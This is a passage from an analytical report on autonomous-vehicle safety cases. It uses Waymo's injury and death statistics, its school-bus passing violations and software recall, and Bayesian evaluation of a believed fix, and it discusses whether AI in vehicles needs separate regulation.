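Even a single recorded crash would be enough to show that the rate is lower than the human one, but estimating the exact factor would take many more. The human benchmark may also be wrong, because human drivers do not report every crash and Waymo's cars do not drive on a typical mix of roads. But if the true human rate were 30% below the benchmark, the 12-fold reduction would still be more than 8-fold. The claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians per mile can therefore hold despite a fairly large error in the benchmark, provided that the crash counts are right.

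Claims about deaths are much weaker. At RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about two people would die over 200 million miles of human driving. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving a Waymo over that distance, the 95% upper limit would be 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, above the benchmark. A single death would raise the limit to 2.4. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 70 miles a day, would take about a year to cover the 75 million miles still needed to reach RAND's total, but that total is enough only if nobody dies. The benchmark also includes rural highways. If the human death rate is lower on the roads Waymo uses, the required distance is longer.

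Waymo has also changed its software many times over those 200 million miles, so the older miles count as evidence for the current version only with the discount that Zhao and colleagues calculated.

A fleet's crash rate in a new city can differ sharply from its overall rate without changing the overall rate much. Suppose a company has driven 190 million miles in its established cities, with one injury crash per million miles, and 10 million miles in new cities, with three per million. Its overall rate is 1.1 per million. If human drivers have two per million everywhere, the company can truthfully say that its cars have 45% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, although they have 50% more in the new cities. A safety case for a new city needs that city's own figures or an argument that the old ones carry over. By RAND's method, the city's own figures would need to cover about 3.9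 million miles without a reported injury to show an injury rate below the human one.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, and regulators are looking for earlier signs of it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested possible indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But a car that illegally passes a school bus may have an empty road ahead, and neither its crash rate nor its following distance would reveal the problem.

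### Stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta

When a school bus in Texas stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a bus showing the same signals. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). The Austin school district reported 19 violations in a letter to the agency, and Atlanta schools recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

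Waymo said it had identified a software issue that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then continuing. It updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). On 10 December it notified NHTSA of a recall of 3,067 vehicles to update their software (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026)). Neither Waymo's explanation, as Axios reports it, nor the NTSB's account attributes the fault to a learned component, so it could have been in hand-written rules or in how several parts worked together.

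Five of the 19 violations in Austin came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates. Some of those five may have happened before 17 November, so they are weak evidence about the version installed that day. Later cases are clearer evidence. Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December. The district again asked Waymo to stop operating while students travelled to and from school, and says the company disagreed with its risk assessment and refused (Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025)). By mid-January 2026 the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

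The NTSB's preliminary account of a violation on 12 January describes a different kind of failure, in which a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit. Many designs for handling uncertainty aim to make the car stop and ask a person, as it did here. If remote assistants get one in 200 such questions wrong, the car will wrongly drive on after one in 200 of the questions it asks, however well its own software recognises buses, unless something else overrides the answer.

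Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A car that stopped for most buses could therefore do better than the drivers around it and still break the law regularly. Waymo's stated belief that it did better than human drivers may have been correct in this sense. Such a car would still not meet the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver, because that driver would stay stopped.

NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a recall worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. This does not prove that the cars got worse, because the period after the update was much longer than the part of the school year before it, and schools were by then looking for violations.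 Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. The bus in the January case had cameras that film passing cars, but a district without them might never learn of such an incident.

Both sides count violations but do not say how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Ten violations in 1,000 encounters would call for a very different response from ten in 100,000. Waymo could estimate the number of encounters from its recordings, although an automatic count might miss any bus that the car failed to recognise.

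### How a believed fix should enter the safety case

After an update, engineers often have good reasons to think they have solved a problem. They may have reproduced the failure in simulation and seen that it no longer occurs with the update. A safety case can use this belief as prior confidence that the violation rate has fallen, and later driving confirms or undermines it.

An invented example shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose the cars used to pass one stopped bus in 100. The engineers are 90% confident that the update has reduced this to one in 1,000, and they see a 10% chance that it changed nothing. If the encounters are independent, Bayes' theorem gives the following results.

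| Record since the update | Confidence that the fix works |
|---|---|
| No encounters yet | 90% |
| 100 buses, no violation | 96% |
| 100 buses, one violation | 69% |
| 200 buses, two violations | 35% |
| 500 buses, five violations | Under 1% |

Even a car that meets the target will occasionally commit a violation, so a single one does not prove that the fix failed. Two violations in 200 make it more likely than not that the update changed nothing. The example leaves out partial success, which is common in practice. If the update had halved the rate to one in 200, the cars would be safer, but the claim in the engineers' safety case would still be false. The engineers would need to give partial success some probability from the start, because otherwise the calculation would allow only for complete success or complete failure.

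The prior confidence needs support from outside the development team. Waymo had reassured the district on 5 November, but further violations followed. A reviewer who knew this would have had reason to start with less than 90% confidence in the next update. Supporting a limit of one violation in 1,000 encounters without a prior takes about 3,000 independent encounters with no violations, or about 4,700 with one. Encounters with the same bus on the same street each morning would provide less evidence, because the street layout is the same and the lighting is often similar.

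The safety case also has to state whether its claim covers the software alone or the whole service, which includes the remote assistant. The software could recognise active school buses and the service could still pass them. The January violation is evidence against a claim that the service does not pass active school buses, however good the November software is. Preventing another such violation requires a separate remedy, perhaps a second opinion before the car moves off, and separate evidence that the remedy works.

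Until that evidence exists, a company can restrict the operating domain. The district's request that Waymo stop driving at school travel times would have done this, and it fits Burton and Herd's advice to begin with narrow conditions and relax them as evidence accumulates. One counter-argument, based on Waymo's 12-fold figure, is that more pedestrians might be injured overall if passengers switched to human-driven cars during those hours. Comparing the two risks requires knowing the risk per encounter with a school bus, which an average over all driving does not show. A less drastic restriction would be to keep the cars off streets with bus stops at those times. Waymo chose to continue operating. The Independent reports that it also worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, which could reduce epistemic uncertainty if unfamiliar signals were part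 of the problem.

### Rules for AI or rules for driving

A child beside a school bus faces the same danger whether a neural network, a hand-written rule or a remote assistant makes the car move off. This is a good reason for safety assurance to focus on the vehicle's behaviour. Nolte and colleagues, who work at the Technical University of Braunschweig and at companies including Mercedes-Benz and Infineon, develop this argument using the example of a pedestrian about to step out between parked cars.

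The analysis starts with a dangerous behaviour, following the lane too fast to brake in time, and derives from it the safety goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users. It then traces this behaviour to a gap in the specification, which never mentioned hidden areas where a pedestrian might be standing. A hand-written planner would have the same gap. The analysis considers learning only after these steps, and concludes that if a learned component handles perception, its training data must include labelled hidden areas. Engineers who skipped the earlier steps might improve the detector's score on visible pedestrians without reducing the danger.

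They also point out that laws and standards define AI so differently that a rule for "AI" may not cover the systems it was meant to cover. They argue that any sufficiently complex rule-based system could count as AI under the EU's AI Act. Two cars that behave identically could then face different obligations because of a disputed definition, or a company could choose a design partly to avoid the AI label.

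Vehicle makers and their suppliers have favoured keeping AI within existing regulations. In *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), their associations, OICA and CLEPA, held that these regulations still worked for machine learning as the industry then used it. The suppliers' association, CLEPA (2025), warned against duplicate or conflicting requirements. The associations are not neutral, because their members would bear the cost of extra rules, but some independent researchers share part of their view. Siddartha Khastgir, who co-wrote the study on moving a car from winter to summer driving, welcomed the UN rules' technology-neutral approach in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

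The case for separate rules starts with the ways learned systems don't fit conventional safety engineering. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list several in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Evaluators often have no agreed right answers to test against. An outside supplier may update a model without telling the company that uses it. The paper is about generative and other advanced AI, and much of this applies poorly to a pedestrian detector, which has one fixed task and uses images that people can label. It applies much better to a car that takes spoken instructions from passengers, especially if another company supplies its language model.

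Japan has raised a similar concern about end-to-end driving. In October 2026 it proposed that the UN group identify the issues specific to such systems and consider whether they need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal mentions limited insight into how the system makes decisions, and difficulty reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Difficulty finding the cause directly affects behaviour-based assurance. If investigators cannot establish why a car passed a school bus, they can only guess which other situations would produce the same error, and repeating the original scene in a test provides little evidence about those situations.

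Nolte and colleagues accept that learned components need specific evidence, for example on the coverage of training data and on whether small changes to an input greatly change the output. They disagree with supporters of separate rules mainly about where the analysis should begin. Starting from behaviour seems right, because it gives the component evidence a claim to support. But evidence from behaviour alone is not enough for rare events. If 200 million miles are too few to establish a death rate, confidence in safety has to come partly from knowledge of the components, including how they fail and what catches their errors.

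The sharpest practical dispute is over updates. A UN draft guidance document of 2023, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that software updates from AI functions should not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities instead audit a manufacturer's AI management system, meaning its processes for data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring, without having to re-approve each model update. This would suit companies that update often, and requiring a full new approval for every small correction could delay safety fixes. But it would also rely heavily on the company's own process for deciding that a fix works. In the school-bus case, Waymo's process had led it to believe by 17 November that the problem was solved, but the district recorded another violation two weeks later. An audited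 process would therefore need a rule for such cases. For instance, the manufacturer could state in advance how many violations in how many encounters would show that an update had failed, and which restriction would then apply.
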